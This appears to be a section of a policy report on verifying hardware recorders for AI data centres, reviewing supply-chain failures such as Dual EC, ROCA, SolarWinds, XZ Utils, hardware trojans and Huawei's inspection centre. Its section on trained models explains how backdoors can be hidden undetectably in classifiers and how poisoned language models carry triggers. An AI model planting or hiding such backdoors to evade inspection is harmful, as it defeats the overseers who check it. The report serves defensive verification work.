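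Bloomberg reported in 2021, citing people involved in Juniper's own investigation, that the intruders belonged to a hacking group linked to the Chinese government. If so, an NSA-designed generator helped a rival state spy on users of an American product. A recorder with a backdoor for A's officials would carry the same risk. Someone else could alter the backdoor to give themselves access instead, and neither A nor B would see any difference in the recorder's output.

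### What the laboratories checked

ScreenOS had passed FIPS 140 validation, in which an accredited laboratory tests a product and government officials review the results. The tests include known-answer tests, which feed an algorithm fixed inputs and compare its output with the correct answers. These are a good way to catch programming errors, but for Dual EC a correct answer showed that the vendor had accurately copied the NSA's algorithm, including its backdoor.

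ScreenOS was validated on the basis that X9.31 was its generator. The laboratory did not notice that X9.31 never ran, probably because it tested the algorithm separately without following the path from the generator to the keys. Checkoway and colleagues suggest tracing the source of the data in each area of memory and measuring which parts of the code run. Either check might have caught the error, and an evaluator of an AI recorder could do both.

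Validation sometimes missed even failures that the tests should have exposed. Bernstein and colleagues examined a validated version of OpenSSL, a widely used free encryption library, that listed Dual EC among its generators. The library's self-test failed whenever they turned Dual EC on. Apparently nobody, including the people responsible for testing it, had ever used the feature.

### ROCA

The ROCA flaw shows that even a much deeper evaluation can miss a lot when nobody appears to be hiding anything. It affected RSA keys generated by smart cards and security chips from the German manufacturer Infineon. An RSA key is built from two large secret primes, p and q. Their product N is public, and the key is secure as long as nobody can work out p and q from it.

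Finding large primes takes a small chip a long time, so Infineon's software looked only among numbers of the form

p = k·M + (65537ᵃ mod M),

where k and a are secret and M is the product of many small primes, 2 · 3 · 5 · 7 and so on. Such a p is never divisible by any of those small primes, which saves time. But it also leaves far fewer possibilities. In a 2,048-bit key, p has 1,024 bits and M has about 970, so k has only a little over 50.

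Matúš Nemec and colleagues, most of them at Masaryk University in Brno, Czech Republic, published the attack in 2017 as *The Return of Coppersmith's Attack*. Don Coppersmith had shown in the 1990s that someone who knows enough about one of the primes can calculate the rest; it is enough to know the prime's remainder when divided by a number about a quarter as long as N. The team replaced M with a smaller number that divides it, which left few enough remainders to try one by one. They estimated that a 1,024-bit key would take at most about 97 processor-days to break, and a 2,048-bit key about 140 processor-years, or $20,000 to $40,000 of rented computing.

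Anyone could recognise a weak key from its public half. Both p and q leave the same remainder as some power of 65537 when divided by any of the small primes in M, so their product N does too. The powers of 65537 leave only 1 or 10 when divided by 11, and only 1, 10 or 26 when divided by 37. About one ordinary key in 60 fits both patterns by chance, and checking a few dozen more small primes makes a false alarm practically impossible. An evaluator who had generated some keys and looked at their remainders could have noticed the pattern, although nobody could have found Dual EC's d that way.

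The software had been in use since at least 2012, on chips with FIPS 140 validation and Common Criteria certificates at EAL5 with additional requirements. Estonia had issued about 750,000 identity cards with the affected chips. Estonians use these cards to sign contracts and vote online, so anyone who broke a card's key could have signed in its owner's name. The government suspended the cards' certificates in early November 2017 and had holders switch to elliptic-curve keys through a software update. It could make the switch quickly because the chips already supported those keys.

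There is no public evidence that anyone planted ROCA, and the wish for speed explains the design well enough.

### EUCLEAK

Infineon's chips also leaked secrets while signing. In September 2024 Thomas Roche of the French security firm NinjaLab published *EUCLEAK*, an attack on Infineon's software for elliptic-curve signatures. For each signature, a chip picks a fresh secret number and calculates its inverse modulo a large prime. Infineon's software did this with a version of Euclid's algorithm whose running time depends on the secret number. Anyone who learns that number for a single signature can calculate the chip's permanent private key.

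Roche measured the running time from the chip's electromagnetic signals. This is a side channel, which leaks information through physical effects such as heat, timing or radiation instead of through the chip's official output. He demonstrated the attack on the YubiKey 5, a small device for logging in to online accounts. An attacker would need to have the device for some minutes, open its case and use equipment costing about $11,000. The maker, Yubico, had replaced Infineon's software in newer versions, but owners could not update devices they had already bought.

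By Roche's count, the flaw had gone unnoticed for 14 years and through about 80 Common Criteria evaluations at the highest level of vulnerability analysis. The attack requires a stolen device and a laboratory, which makes it a minor worry for most people but a much greater one for an AI recorder, because the host could measure the recorder for months. If the host extracted the recorder's private key, it could sign false readings that the inspector would accept as genuine.

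### How often certified products fail

The research group in Brno that worked on ROCA also runs sec-certs, the collection of certificates that includes Panda's. Adam Janovsky and colleagues used it to match Common Criteria certificates to flaws listed in the US government's public database of security flaws. They found that products certified under certain evaluation requirements tended to have fewer and less serious flaws. This is some evidence that careful evaluation is worthwhile, though vendors that choose strict evaluations may also be better at building secure products.

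*Chain of trust* (2024), a related study by the same group, uses 5,394 certificates to trace how certified products depend on one another. A bank card, for example, may rely on a certified chip that the chip's maker had evaluated separately. The group found about a dozen components so widely used that at least a tenth of all certified products relied on each one. A flaw in one of these components can therefore undermine hundreds of certificates, and evaluators of the products that rely on it have usually accepted its certificate without repeating the work. A and B could have this problem if they bought two recorders from different vendors and both contained the same security chip.

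The number of known flaws in a product is a poor guide to how many remain. In September 2017 the database listed nothing about ROCA, so Infineon's chips would have appeared sound. Researchers can buy a YubiKey for the price of a meal, but few outsiders could obtain a specialised recorder. A recorder might therefore go five years without a reported flaw simply because no one had looked for one.

### What the certificates promised

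Certifiers usually respond to such cases by saying that a certificate covers only stated claims at a stated level. This is true, but buyers often expect a certificate to cover more.

The reply is correct for Dual EC but not very reassuring. Validation was meant to establish that a product followed the standard, and a product with the backdoor did follow it. The people responsible for the standard had received warnings about Q and kept it anyway. So A and B would need to evaluate the standard, including the origin of every constant in it, as carefully as the product.

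Juniper's case is harder to excuse because its validation named X9.31 as the generator, so the claim included that X9.31 ran. The laboratory could more reasonably have missed the intruders' change, which replaced one unexplained number with another. To catch it, the laboratory would have had to compare each new release with the last and ask Juniper to explain every difference.

Infineon defended itself over ROCA by saying that Germany's BSI had certified the software and that nobody had known of a mathematical weakness at the time. The attack was new, so evaluators could not have tested for it. But it built on Coppersmith's method, which was about twenty years old, and a cryptologist should have been uneasy about generating primes with so much structure to save time. The Common Criteria leave the quality of cryptographic algorithms to national schemes, so a foreign buyer could not easily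 tell how closely anyone had studied Infineon's.

EUCLEAK is the hardest case to reconcile with the certifiers' reply, because the evaluations explicitly covered skilled attackers with physical access to the chip, and side channels are among the main things that smart card laboratories test for. Laboratories work to a budget and a deadline, whereas Roche could spend as long as he liked on one chip. A foreign intelligence service attacking a recorder would have as much time as he did, and many more people.

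## Tampering between certification and use

A certificate describes the product that a laboratory examined, but the customer may receive something different. Even if evaluators missed nothing in States A and B's recorder, someone could still alter it at the chip factory, on the way to the data centre, or through a software update. If the recorder relies on a trained AI model, someone could also hide a backdoor in the model's weights.

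### Interception in transit

*Stealthy Techniques Can Crack Some of SIGINT's Hardest Targets* (2010), an article from the NSA's internal newsletter, describes how the agency tampered with network equipment. With help from other intelligence agencies, the NSA intercepted routers and servers that its targets had ordered and took them to a secret location. Staff opened the boxes, installed implants called beacons, repacked the devices and sent them on to the targets. Once a device was running, its beacon contacted the NSA.

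In one case, a beacon in equipment bound for Syria's state telecommunications company called back after several months. The NSA had known that the devices would be part of Syria's internet backbone, and it then discovered that a mobile phone network used the same backbone. The agency could now collect records of who had called whom and where they were. It also gained access to the content of some calls and to records from other mobile networks in the region.

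The article calls such interceptions some of the most productive operations of the unit that carried them out. The agency was advertising its successes to its own staff, and the article does not mention how often an implant failed or a customer found one. Besides parcels leaving the United States, the NSA intercepted at least one shipment overseas. According to NSA (2013), an internal presentation, a joint team did this after the agency had obtained plans for a classified internet-telephone network.

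The journalist Glenn Greenwald published the 2010 article in May 2014. *NSA Reportedly Adds Backdoors To US-Made Routers* (Schwartz, 2014) reports that, according to him, the agency repackaged the devices with a factory seal, so a customer who checked the seal would have been reassured.

One of the photographs showed a Cisco box. The American company replied in *Internet Security Necessary for Global Technology Economy* that it did not work with any government to weaken its products, and that it should be able to count on its own government not to interfere with lawful deliveries. *Cisco CEO asks Obama to curb NSA surveillance* (Scuiletti, 2014) reported that its chief executive, John Chambers, complained to President Obama in a letter. But Cisco could repair little, because the leaked material, as its *Customer Recommendations* pointed out, named no specific products or techniques and disclosed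 no new vulnerability. The company advised customers to secure their networks and monitor their traffic. Monitoring is sensible because an implant has to communicate eventually, but the one in Syria took months to do so.

*Cisco Shipping Equipment to Fake Addresses to Foil NSA Interception* (Schneier, 2015) reports that Cisco later offered to ship equipment to fake addresses, which makes it harder for an intelligence service to pick out one customer's parcel. It does not help if the service can read the vendor's order records or has somebody in the factory.

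The Common Criteria cover delivery, but mainly by requiring the vendor to have a suitable procedure and follow it. Cisco could have followed a perfect procedure and still lost control of the device between its warehouse and the customer. There was no check on arrival, which would have required the customer to have a trusted reference device, or detailed images of one, for comparison.

### Updates that carried a genuine signature

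Vendors protect software updates with digital signatures. The vendor calculates the hash of an update and signs it with a private key, and the customer's computer checks the signature with the matching public key. A valid signature shows that someone with the vendor's key signed this exact file, but not that the file contains what the vendor's programmers wrote.

SolarWinds, a Texas company, sells Orion, a program that monitors an organisation's network and so has access to much of what happens there. Russia's foreign intelligence service broke into the company as early as January 2019, according to *Federal Response to SolarWinds and Microsoft Exchange Incidents* (2022), a report by GAO, the US Congress's audit office. The intruders first tested whether they could add code without anyone noticing, and SolarWinds sent the harmless test code to customers in an October 2019 update (Krebs on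 Security, 2021).

The backdoor followed in February 2020. CrowdStrike's *SUNSPOT* analyses the tool that the intruders left on SolarWinds' build system, the computers that compile source code into the finished program. When someone started a build of Orion, the tool replaced a source file with a version containing the backdoor just before compilation. SolarWinds signed the result and distributed it as a normal update.

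Customers could download the altered updates from late March to early June 2020. The backdoor stayed inactive for about two weeks after installation, then collected information about the customer's systems and sent it to the intruders, who chose whom to attack further. According to GAO, SolarWinds estimated that nearly 18,000 customers could have received the backdoor, but that the intruders compromised fewer than 100. The victims included nine US federal agencies.

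None of the government's checks on the software found the backdoor. GAO's *SolarWinds Cyberattack Demands Significant Federal and Private Sector Response* recounts that the security company FireEye detected an intrusion into its own systems in November 2020 and later informed SolarWinds. The detection came more than a year after the test code went out.

Orion had also passed a Common Criteria evaluation. CCN's *Certification Report*, dated 7 February 2019, covers a version for the US federal government. The laboratory, certifier and assurance level were the same as for Panda's program, so the evaluators did not have to read the source code. But even a perfect evaluation would have missed the backdoor, because the laboratory finished its work in July 2018, before the backdoor existed.

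The certificate warned that customers had to switch off Orion's check for updates to stay in the certified configuration, because an update might install a version that nobody had evaluated. A customer who did this would have avoided the backdoor but missed later fixes. The evaluation had also confirmed that SolarWinds had a procedure for correcting flaws, yet a customer who installed a correction was no longer using the certified product.

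### XZ Utils

XZ Utils is a free, open-source set of data-compression tools that many Linux systems include. Anyone could read its source code, but someone with the right to publish new versions planted a backdoor in version 5.6.0, released in late February 2024, and version 5.6.1, released on 9 March.

Most of the malicious code was in the project's public repository, disguised as compressed test files. The instruction that activated it was only in the release files, the packages that Linux distributors download. According to Hackaday's *Security Alert* (2024), someone looking at the repository would therefore have seen nothing wrong. The instruction also ran only under certain conditions, such as when a distributor was building a package for Debian or a related family of systems.

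The target was SSH, a program that administrators use to log in to remote computers. SSH does not use XZ's compression library directly, but several Linux distributions had modified it to work with another component that does. An evaluator who examined only SSH's code could have missed this connection.

Andres Freund, a software developer rather than a security researcher, found the xz backdoor because SSH logins on his test system had become slow. Freund (2024), *backdoor in upstream xz/liblzma leading to ssh server compromise*, reports that a failed login took about 0.8 seconds instead of 0.3. He had also seen memory errors, which the attacker tried to remove in version 5.6.1. He announced the discovery on 29 March, less than five weeks after the first affected release.

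Nobody has a reliable count of the affected computers. Freund wrote that few distributions had adopted the new versions, most of them only in pre-release systems. If the code had gone unnoticed, it would probably have spread much further within months.

Checking the signature would not have helped here either. Liguori (2024) warned in reply to Freund that the attacker clearly had the project's signing key and could have altered older releases too. Freund thought an outsider was less likely to have taken over the account, because its owner had discussed supposed fixes with other developers over several weeks. A state that planted an engineer at a recorder's vendor would have the same advantage.

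### Matching a program to its source code

In both cases, the distributed program did not match the source code that a reviewer would have read. A reproducible build lets outsiders check for this. Normally, two people who compile the same source code get slightly different programs, because compilers may include the date, the names of folders or the order in which they processed files. Developers can remove these differences and record exactly which tools they used. Anyone can then compile the source and compare the result's hash with that of the vendor's program. British inspectors found it hard to reproduce builds of the software in Huawei's equipment.

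Such a comparison would very probably have exposed the SolarWinds backdoor. The intruders swapped the source file only on the company's build system, so compiling the stored source code on a clean computer would have produced a different program. A and B could each compile every recorder update on their own computers and refuse to install it unless both hashes matched the vendor's.

Comparing hashes of independent builds would have been less effective against the XZ backdoor. Testers who built from the release files would all have produced the same backdoored program, with matching hashes. They would also have had to compare the release files with the repository and ask why the two differed.

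Ken Thompson, one of the creators of the Unix operating system, described a deeper problem in his 1984 lecture *Reflections on Trusting Trust*. A compiler is itself a program, and developers usually compile a new version of it with the old one. Thompson's attacker changes the compiler so that it does two extra things:

- When it compiles the login program, it adds a secret password.
- When it compiles a compiler, it adds both of these changes to the result.

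The attacker compiles this version once and then deletes the changes from the source code, but the compiled program is still infected. Whenever anyone uses it to compile the clean source, it produces another infected compiler. Reading all the source code does not reveal the infection, and a reproducible build does not help if everyone uses the same infected compiler. The idea was not entirely new. *Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling* (2010), a paper by David Wheeler, cites a 1974 security evaluation of the Multics operating system alongside Thompson's lecture.

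Wheeler (2009), in *Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling*, worked out a reply that uses a second, independent compiler. Call the suspect compiler program C, its source code S and the independent compiler T, and write C(S) for the program that C produces from S. The tester compiles S twice:

C₁ = T(S)

C₂ = C₁(S)

C₁ will not be identical to C, because T translates source code in its own way. But if T is clean, C₁ does exactly what S specifies. If C is clean too, C and C₁ behave alike and must produce the same output from the same input. A compiler that compiles itself satisfies C(S) = C, so

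C₂ = C₁(S) = C(S) = C.

An infected C also reproduces itself when it compiles S, so compiling S with C does not expose the infection. The infected compiler did not produce C₁, so C₂ is clean and differs from C.

The test works even if T has faults or a backdoor of its own, as long as T translates S correctly and does not add the same hidden changes as C. A and B could therefore each use a compiler from their own country. To evade both tests, a saboteur would have to corrupt two unrelated compilers in matching ways. The compilers must also produce the same output from the same input each time, or the comparison would fail even without tampering.

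If C₂ and C match, the tester knows that the compiler corresponds to its source code. Someone must still read that source code, because a backdoor written openly in S would appear in both programs. All of these programs also run on chips, which might not work as specified.

### Trojans in chips

A hardware trojan is a hidden change to a chip that alters what it does. The obvious way to make one is to add circuitry, but someone with a microscope might notice it. Becker (2013) presented a method that adds no circuitry, and *Stealthy Dopant-Level Hardware Trojans* (Becker, Regazzoni and colleagues, 2014) is an extended version of that work.

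Manufacturers add small amounts of other elements, called dopants, to silicon to control how parts of a transistor conduct electricity. Becker and colleagues changed the type of dopant in a few existing transistors, which can fix a transistor's output permanently at 0 or 1. Threatpost's *Researchers Develop Undetectable Hardware Trojans* reports that, because all the wiring still looks correct, the team expected the change to escape most detection methods, including detailed optical inspection and comparison with a chip known to be good.

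The researchers applied the idea to the design of a random-number generator in Intel processors. By fixing most of the bits that the generator should have varied, an attacker could cut the number of possible outputs from 2¹²⁸ to 2³², about four billion, which an ordinary computer can search. Later processing inside the generator scrambled the remaining variation, so the output still looked random and passed the chip's self-test. Unlike Dual EC's weakness, this one would be introduced at the factory, so the chips could have it even if the standard and the design were sound.

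Becker and colleagues noted that nobody had yet reported a hardware trojan in practice, so the documented cases of interception and poisoned updates are better evidence of what governments do. An agency that can alter an update has little need to tamper with a chip, which is harder. That could change if A and B secured everything else.

Inspectors can look for altered circuits by dissolving a chip's layers and comparing it with its design. In *Red Team vs. Blue Team*, Puschner, Kison and colleagues (2023) tested how well this works on four chips from different manufacturing generations, labelled 90, 65, 40 and 28 nanometres, where a smaller number means newer and denser circuits. A red team made small changes to the design files, which created the same kind of mismatch as manufacturing altered chips but was cheaper. A blue team then photographed the chips with an electron microscope and used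 software to search for the differences, without knowing where they were.

The blue team found 37 of the 40 changes. According to Electronics For You, it found every change in the three older generations but had trouble with the 28-nanometre chip, where a speck of dirt could hide a whole row of cells. Cells are the small standard circuits that designers use to build a chip. In Ruhr University Bochum's *Detecting manipulations in microchips*, Steffen Becker, one of the researchers, said he hoped machine learning would catch the changes they had missed on the smallest chips.

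The software also raised about 500 false alarms among more than 1.5 million cells. That is only one cell in 3,000, but false alarms still greatly outnumbered real changes. Experts would have to examine every alarm, and a government accused of sabotage based on such an alarm would have good reason to object.

This is encouraging for a recorder with simple chips. A and B could choose a 40-nanometre design, which would be far too slow for training AI models but quite adequate for reading a power meter. They would still face some serious limits:

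- The inspectors need the complete design files, which vendors usually guard closely.
- Puschner and colleagues assumed that the original layout was free of backdoors. A trojan that the designer put in the files would match the chip perfectly.
- The software compared visible shapes, so it could miss a trojan that changes only the dopants.
- The inspection destroys the chip, so nobody can install the one that passed.

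A and B would therefore have to test samples. Suppose they buy 1,000 recorders, of which a saboteur has altered 10. If they choose 50 at random and destroy them in testing, there is about a 60 per cent chance that none of the 50 has been altered. Sampling works much better against a factory that alters every chip than against an agency that alters a few.

More recent work on newer chips is less reassuring. *Trojan Insertion versus Layout Defenses for Modern ICs* describes a contest in which four teams, totalling 23 designers, tried to make 7-nanometre layouts resistant to trojans while three attackers repeatedly tried to insert them. Even the highly optimised layouts had some weaknesses that the attackers could exploit. Because the contest used designs instead of manufactured chips, it measured how easily someone could add a trojan but not how easily an inspector would find one. States that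 consider chips too hard to verify could look for checking methods that do not depend on trusting the chips.

### Backdoors in trained models

A recorder might use a trained model to judge whether a pattern of power use or network traffic looks like a forbidden training run. Reading the recorder's source code would then not be enough to check it, because the model's behaviour depends on its weights, which may be millions of numbers with no obvious individual meaning.

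*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proved that whoever trains a model can sometimes hide a backdoor that no practical test will find. The proof covers classifiers, which sort inputs into categories such as "permitted" and "forbidden". An attacker with a secret key can change any input very slightly so that the classifier gives a different answer. To anyone without the key, the model appears to perform normally.

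The first construction in "Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models" works for any classifier. The attacker adds a component that checks whether small details of the input contain a valid digital signature, and changes the answer if they do. An inspector who can only feed inputs to the model and read its answers cannot feasibly find even one input on which the altered model differs from the original. Seeing some of the inputs that trigger the change does not help the inspector make new ones. The proof assumes only that nobody can forge the signatures, an assumption most secure communication already relies on. However, an inspector who can read the weights may recognise the added component.

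The second construction withstands an inspector who has the weights and all the training data, but it applies only to certain simple models. One of these classifies an input x by the sign of

w₁ cos(2π(g₁·x + b₁)) + w₂ cos(2π(g₂·x + b₂)) + …

An honest trainer picks the g's and b's at random and learns only the w's from data. A dishonest trainer does the same, except that it chooses the g's so that, for some secret s, each g·s is very close to a whole number plus one half. Adding s to the input then shifts every cosine by about half a turn, which reverses the sign of each cosine and therefore of the whole sum and the model's answer.

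To anyone who does not know s, the rigged g's look like ordinary random numbers. Goldwasser and colleagues proved that telling them apart would require efficiently solving Continuous Learning With Errors, a mathematical problem that cryptologists believe is very hard. They proved a similar result, under a different assumption, for simple neural networks with one hidden layer. They did not prove that every large modern model can hide such a backdoor. But if the assumptions hold, their results rule out a general test that certifies any trained model as clean.

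Goldwasser and colleagues showed that signature-based backdoors can survive further training. Adding random noise to each input can disrupt the secret signal that triggers the backdoor, but only if the defender knows roughly how large the signal is. An attacker who knows about the noise can prepare a larger signal.

A more promising remedy is to control the training. The dishonest trainer in the second construction needs to choose the random numbers, so A and B could generate them jointly, using a protocol in which neither can control the result. They would also need evidence that the training followed the agreed procedure. For a small model, each state could repeat the training and compare hashes, provided they made the process exactly repeatable. A cryptographic proof that the procedure was followed is also possible, but takes considerably more computation than the training.

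Joint random numbers do not prevent someone from poisoning the training data by adding examples that teach the model to react to a secret trigger. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, found a limit to how well an attacker can hide such a trigger. Suppose the secret rule for which inputs count as triggers enters training only through labels that mark each example as a trigger or not. A defender who has as many of these examples can then learn any rule the model can learn from them, by repeating the attacker's training.

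Experiments on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters supported this. When the secret was a single position in the input, the attack and the defender's reconstruction of it became more reliable at the same rate. When recovering the rule was as hard as a standard cryptographic problem, neither did better than chance.

This result helps defenders, but it would be of limited help to A. Kaneko's defender already has labelled examples of the trigger, which A would probably lack because B would be unlikely to use its trigger before it needed to. Reconstructing a rule from examples is also a different task from discovering that a model has a backdoor at all. The result does not apply to an attacker who tampers with the random numbers, as in Goldwasser and colleagues' work, or writes the backdoor directly into the weights.

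A and B would therefore be safer if the recorder used fixed rules that people can read, such as a limit on total power use or on traffic between machines. If they needed a trained model to interpret the readings, each state could run its own model on the recorder's output, so that a backdoor in one model would not affect the other state's interpretation.

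## Inspection centres for distrusted vendors: Huawei and Kaspersky

Britain openly distrusted Huawei, the Chinese maker of telephone and internet equipment, but let its network operators buy from the company and relied on inspection to keep the risk tolerable. States A and B might do the same if no neutral vendor satisfied them both, with A building the recorder and B's engineers inspecting it.

### How the British centre worked

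Huawei opened the Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) in Banbury, Oxfordshire, in November 2010 under an agreement with the British government. Parliament's intelligence committee warned of the risk of Huawei "effectively policing themselves" (quoted in ISPreview, 2013). The committee wanted the centre's staff to work for GCHQ, Britain's electronic intelligence agency. At a minimum, it asked for stronger oversight and more government involvement in choosing staff (UK National Security Adviser, *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre*, 2013).

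The government chose something close to the minimum. GCHQ gained a larger role in hiring key staff, SecurityWeek reported, and an oversight board began work in early 2014. The HCSEC Oversight Board's *Annual Report 2018* sets out who did what:

| Task | Who did it |
|---|---|
| Owning and paying for the centre | Huawei |
| Vetting staff and leading senior appointments | GCHQ and its cybersecurity arm, the NCSC |
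| Choosing which products to examine | The centre, the NCSC and network operators, with the NCSC's approval |
| Checking the staff's technical skill | The NCSC |
| Auditing the centre's independence from Huawei's headquarters | Ernst & Young, at the government's expense |

Permanent staff needed the same security clearance as British intelligence officers. Clearance usually took six months, and new recruits worked under escort until they had it. Three recruits failed the vetting in 2017 and had to leave.

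The head of the NCSC chaired the oversight board, and a senior Huawei executive was deputy chair. The other members came from Huawei's British branch, the centre itself, government departments, BT and Vodafone. They tried to reach consensus, but GCHQ had the final say. Each year the board reported to the National Security Adviser, who informed ministers and Parliament. All the members agreed on the critical reports of 2018 and 2019, so Huawei could not easily dismiss the reports as hostile.

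The inspectors read Huawei's source code in a secure building and tested its equipment on copies of the operators' networks. They reported each flaw to the NCSC, the affected operators and Huawei at the same time. If a flaw was nationally significant, they could delay giving Huawei the full details, as they did in 2019. GCHQ also spies on foreign networks, so Huawei accepted the kind of risk that Symantec had refused in Russia.

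Ernst & Young found no major threat to the centre's independence. But Huawei controlled the supply of what the centre inspected, and in 2020 it delivered six of nine requested hardware items late. The board was satisfied that these delays did no harm. A vendor with something to hide could deliver items late on purpose to slow an inspection without refusing it.

### Code that did not match the product

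For some years, the inspectors in Banbury read incomplete code because Huawei's headquarters had extracted only part of the source code from its archives to send them. Headquarters sent everything again by December 2017, and all the new packages contained more code than the old ones.

The inspectors also had to show that this code was what ran in British networks. They tried to compile it themselves and compare the result with Huawei's program. This was a looser version of a reproducible build, because they accepted differences they could explain. In a trial with four products, they had succeeded with only one by 2018. No British operator could install that version of the product, because it depended on other software their networks did not have.

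The HCSEC Oversight Board's *Annual Report 2019* faults Huawei's build process. The computers that compiled the programs still contained leftovers from earlier builds. Some tools were long out of date, and some could produce different programs from the same source code. The NCSC had first demanded better control of the process in 2010. When the centre described many of the problems in 2016, Huawei rejected its findings.

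In both years, the board could give only "limited assurance" that Britain could manage the risks from Huawei's equipment in the long term. One of the main reasons was that the source code had not been matched to the program.

### Seventy copies of the same library

At a meeting in Shanghai in June 2018, Huawei presented its procedure for managing the software components in its products. The NCSC then chose a component on the spot, the encryption library OpenSSL, and had engineers search Huawei's live development database for it, so Huawei had no chance to clean up the database first. The search found an unmanageable number of permitted versions, including some with known flaws.

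The centre also compared two major versions of the software for a 4G base station. The older one contained 70 full copies of OpenSSL, from four different releases, and 304 partial copies. If researchers found a flaw in OpenSSL, Huawei would have had to find and repair every affected copy. The newer version had only six full copies and 17 partial ones, but it still appeared to contain code with ten publicly known flaws, some dating back to 2006.

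Huawei's code also used unsafe functions to copy data in memory. These functions do not check whether the data fit in the space provided, so an attacker who sends too much may overwrite part of the program. Huawei's own rules called for safe versions that do check, but on a circuit board that handled messages from outside, about 11 per cent of the direct calls to one family of copying functions used unsafe versions. Some programmers had also defined functions with "safe" in the name that called the unsafe ones, which made the calls look safe to anyone reading the rest of the code. The report suggests that some developers may have been hiding bad practice instead of correcting it.

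Many Huawei products also ran on an old operating system in which all programs shared the same memory, so a flaw in one could expose the rest. The operating system's supplier was about to end normal support, but the products would remain in use for years.

The centre had only 38 staff at the end of 2018, but it completed 39 product evaluations that year and reported several hundred flaws and other issues. Huawei made the work harder by supplying different versions of the same product. According to the HCSEC Oversight Board's *Annual Report 2020*, the inspectors had to examine five versions of one 5G base station for four operators. A recorder for AI data centres could be much smaller, and A and B could insist on a single version.

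### Bad engineering or sabotage

The NCSC attributed the defects to poor engineering, which many kinds of attacker could exploit, and did not believe that they resulted from interference by the Chinese state. Huawei (2019) went further in its response, saying the board's report confirmed that its equipment had no backdoors.

The report does not support that. The NCSC had offered an explanation for the flaws the centre found, but the centre still could not show that it was reading the right code. A deliberate flaw would also have been hard to spot among several hundred careless ones. Bad engineering makes it harder for an honest vendor to prove its innocence, though none of this is evidence that anyone planted a flaw.

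Huawei promised to spend $2 billion over five years on improving its software. In 2019 the centre found critical flaws in equipment for fixed-line networks, and Huawei's repair introduced another major problem. By the end of that year, the inspectors had matched eight product builds to their source code. Huawei promised that they would be able to do the same for every official release of its network products sold in Britain from December 2020. The HCSEC Oversight Board's *Annual Report 2021* records that Huawei had fixed all the flaws the centre reported in 2020, but that the general quality of its software had not improved.

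### Why Britain removed Huawei from 5G

By then Britain had decided to remove Huawei from its 5G networks. In January 2020 the government had barred the company from the core of a 5G network, where the most sensitive functions are, but allowed it to supply up to 35 per cent of the outer part, which connects phones to the masts. In July the UK government's *Huawei to be removed from UK 5G networks by 2027* (2020) announced that buying new Huawei 5G equipment would be banned after 31 December and that existing equipment had to be removed by the end of 2027.

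The centre had not found a backdoor in the meantime. The official reason was a change in American export rules in May 2020, which cut Huawei off from chips it had designed itself if they were made with American technology. The NCSC expected Huawei either to fit other companies' chips into products designed for its own, or to develop new chips in a hurry with unfamiliar tools. Either would probably make the products worse. The centre would also have to examine the new tools, and the NCSC thought it might be impossible to gain confidence in the resulting equipment.

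The rules also threatened the inspections directly. The centre legally belonged to Huawei's British branch, which was under American sanctions, so Huawei might no longer be able to send the centre designs or compiled programs. To keep the centre running, Huawei and the NCSC agreed to transfer it to a separate company in November 2020. An inspection agreement between A and B could have the same weakness if a third state controlled technology that the recorder or its inspectors needed.

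The decision also had political reasons. Meyer (2020), in *The U.K. is finally banning Huawei's 5G equipment*, described it as giving in to pressure from the United States and many Conservative members of Parliament. Segal (2020) also mentioned the pandemic and China's crackdown in Hong Kong. The NCSC's argument is technically sound, but it rests on a sanction that the United States designed to damage Huawei. American pressure therefore contributed to the decision even if British ministers considered only the technical advice.

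Even without the sanctions, a code review could have settled little of the British case against Huawei. The NCSC (2020) gave five reasons for treating the company as a high-risk vendor:

- It already had a large share of the British market.
- China's National Intelligence Law of 2017 could oblige it to act against Britain.
- The Chinese state had carried out cyberattacks on Britain and would continue to do so.
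- Its engineering was poor and its processes were opaque.
- American sanctions made its supplies less reliable.

Only the fourth concerns anything the inspectors in Banbury could find. The other four would have remained even if Huawei had written flawless code and matched every program to its source code.

### Kaspersky opens its code

Kaspersky, an antivirus company based in Moscow, offered inspections on its own initiative. In September 2017 the US government ordered federal agencies to remove its software. Kaspersky responded by opening a series of "transparency centres", the first in Zurich in November 2018, where officials and business customers could read the source code and the rules for detecting viruses. Visitors could also compile the program and compare it with the version on sale, which at least in principle gave them the check that Huawei's inspectors struggled to carry out.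 But they came only for visits, whereas the staff in Banbury worked on Huawei's products all year.

Antivirus programs send suspicious files to the vendor for analysis. Kaspersky moved the storage and processing of such files from users in Europe, North America and some other regions to Zurich. Like Crypto AG's customers, it treated a Swiss location as a reason for trust, but its headquarters and many of its developers stayed in Russia.

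Antivirus software is unusually hard to clear by inspection because it can read almost every file on a computer and the vendor may change its detection rules several times a day. The security researcher Patrick Wardle altered the rules on his own copy of Kaspersky's program so that it flagged documents marked top secret, without needing to change the program itself. Other companies' antivirus software works in much the same way.

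American newspapers reported in October 2017 that Russian spies had used Kaspersky's software to find secret NSA files on an agency employee's home computer. Kaspersky denied helping the spies. It said its program had uploaded the files because they contained hacking tools, which the program was supposed to detect, and that the company had deleted them. On either account, the files could have left the computer through a feature that any reviewer would have approved.

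In June 2024 the US Commerce Department banned the sale of Kaspersky's antivirus software to new customers from 20 July, and updates for existing customers from 29 September. The department argued that the Russian government could compel the company to hand over data, install malicious code or withhold updates. Kaspersky had offered to let a trusted third party verify its products, but the department did not think this would remove the risk. The company complained that the decision was based on geopolitics and theoretical concerns, not on an evaluation of its products.

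That September, many American customers found that Kaspersky's software had removed itself and installed UltraAV, another company's antivirus program. Kaspersky had arranged the change so that they would not lose protection, and said it had told them by email. But the change also showed that Kaspersky could put a completely different program on its customers' computers overnight, even if a visitor to its Zurich centre had inspected the original code the day before.

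### Present code and future orders

Both bans rely partly on the argument that a government's legal power over a vendor matters more than the vendor's present code. An update can replace the code that a reviewer inspected, and a vendor secretly ordered to issue such an update may have no court in which to challenge the order. This argument is strong for a product that needs regular updates from its vendor.

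It is less useful for choosing a vendor, because many governments have such powers. Newspapers reported in February 2025 that Britain had secretly ordered Apple to provide access to its customers' encrypted backups. China could cite that order as a reason to reject a recorder made in Britain. Apple withdrew the feature from British customers and challenged the order before a tribunal, which would be much harder for a company in Moscow or Shenzhen. But courts don't protect customers from a vendor that willingly helps a government, as Boris Hagelin did when he weakened his customers' security for years without any law obliging him to.

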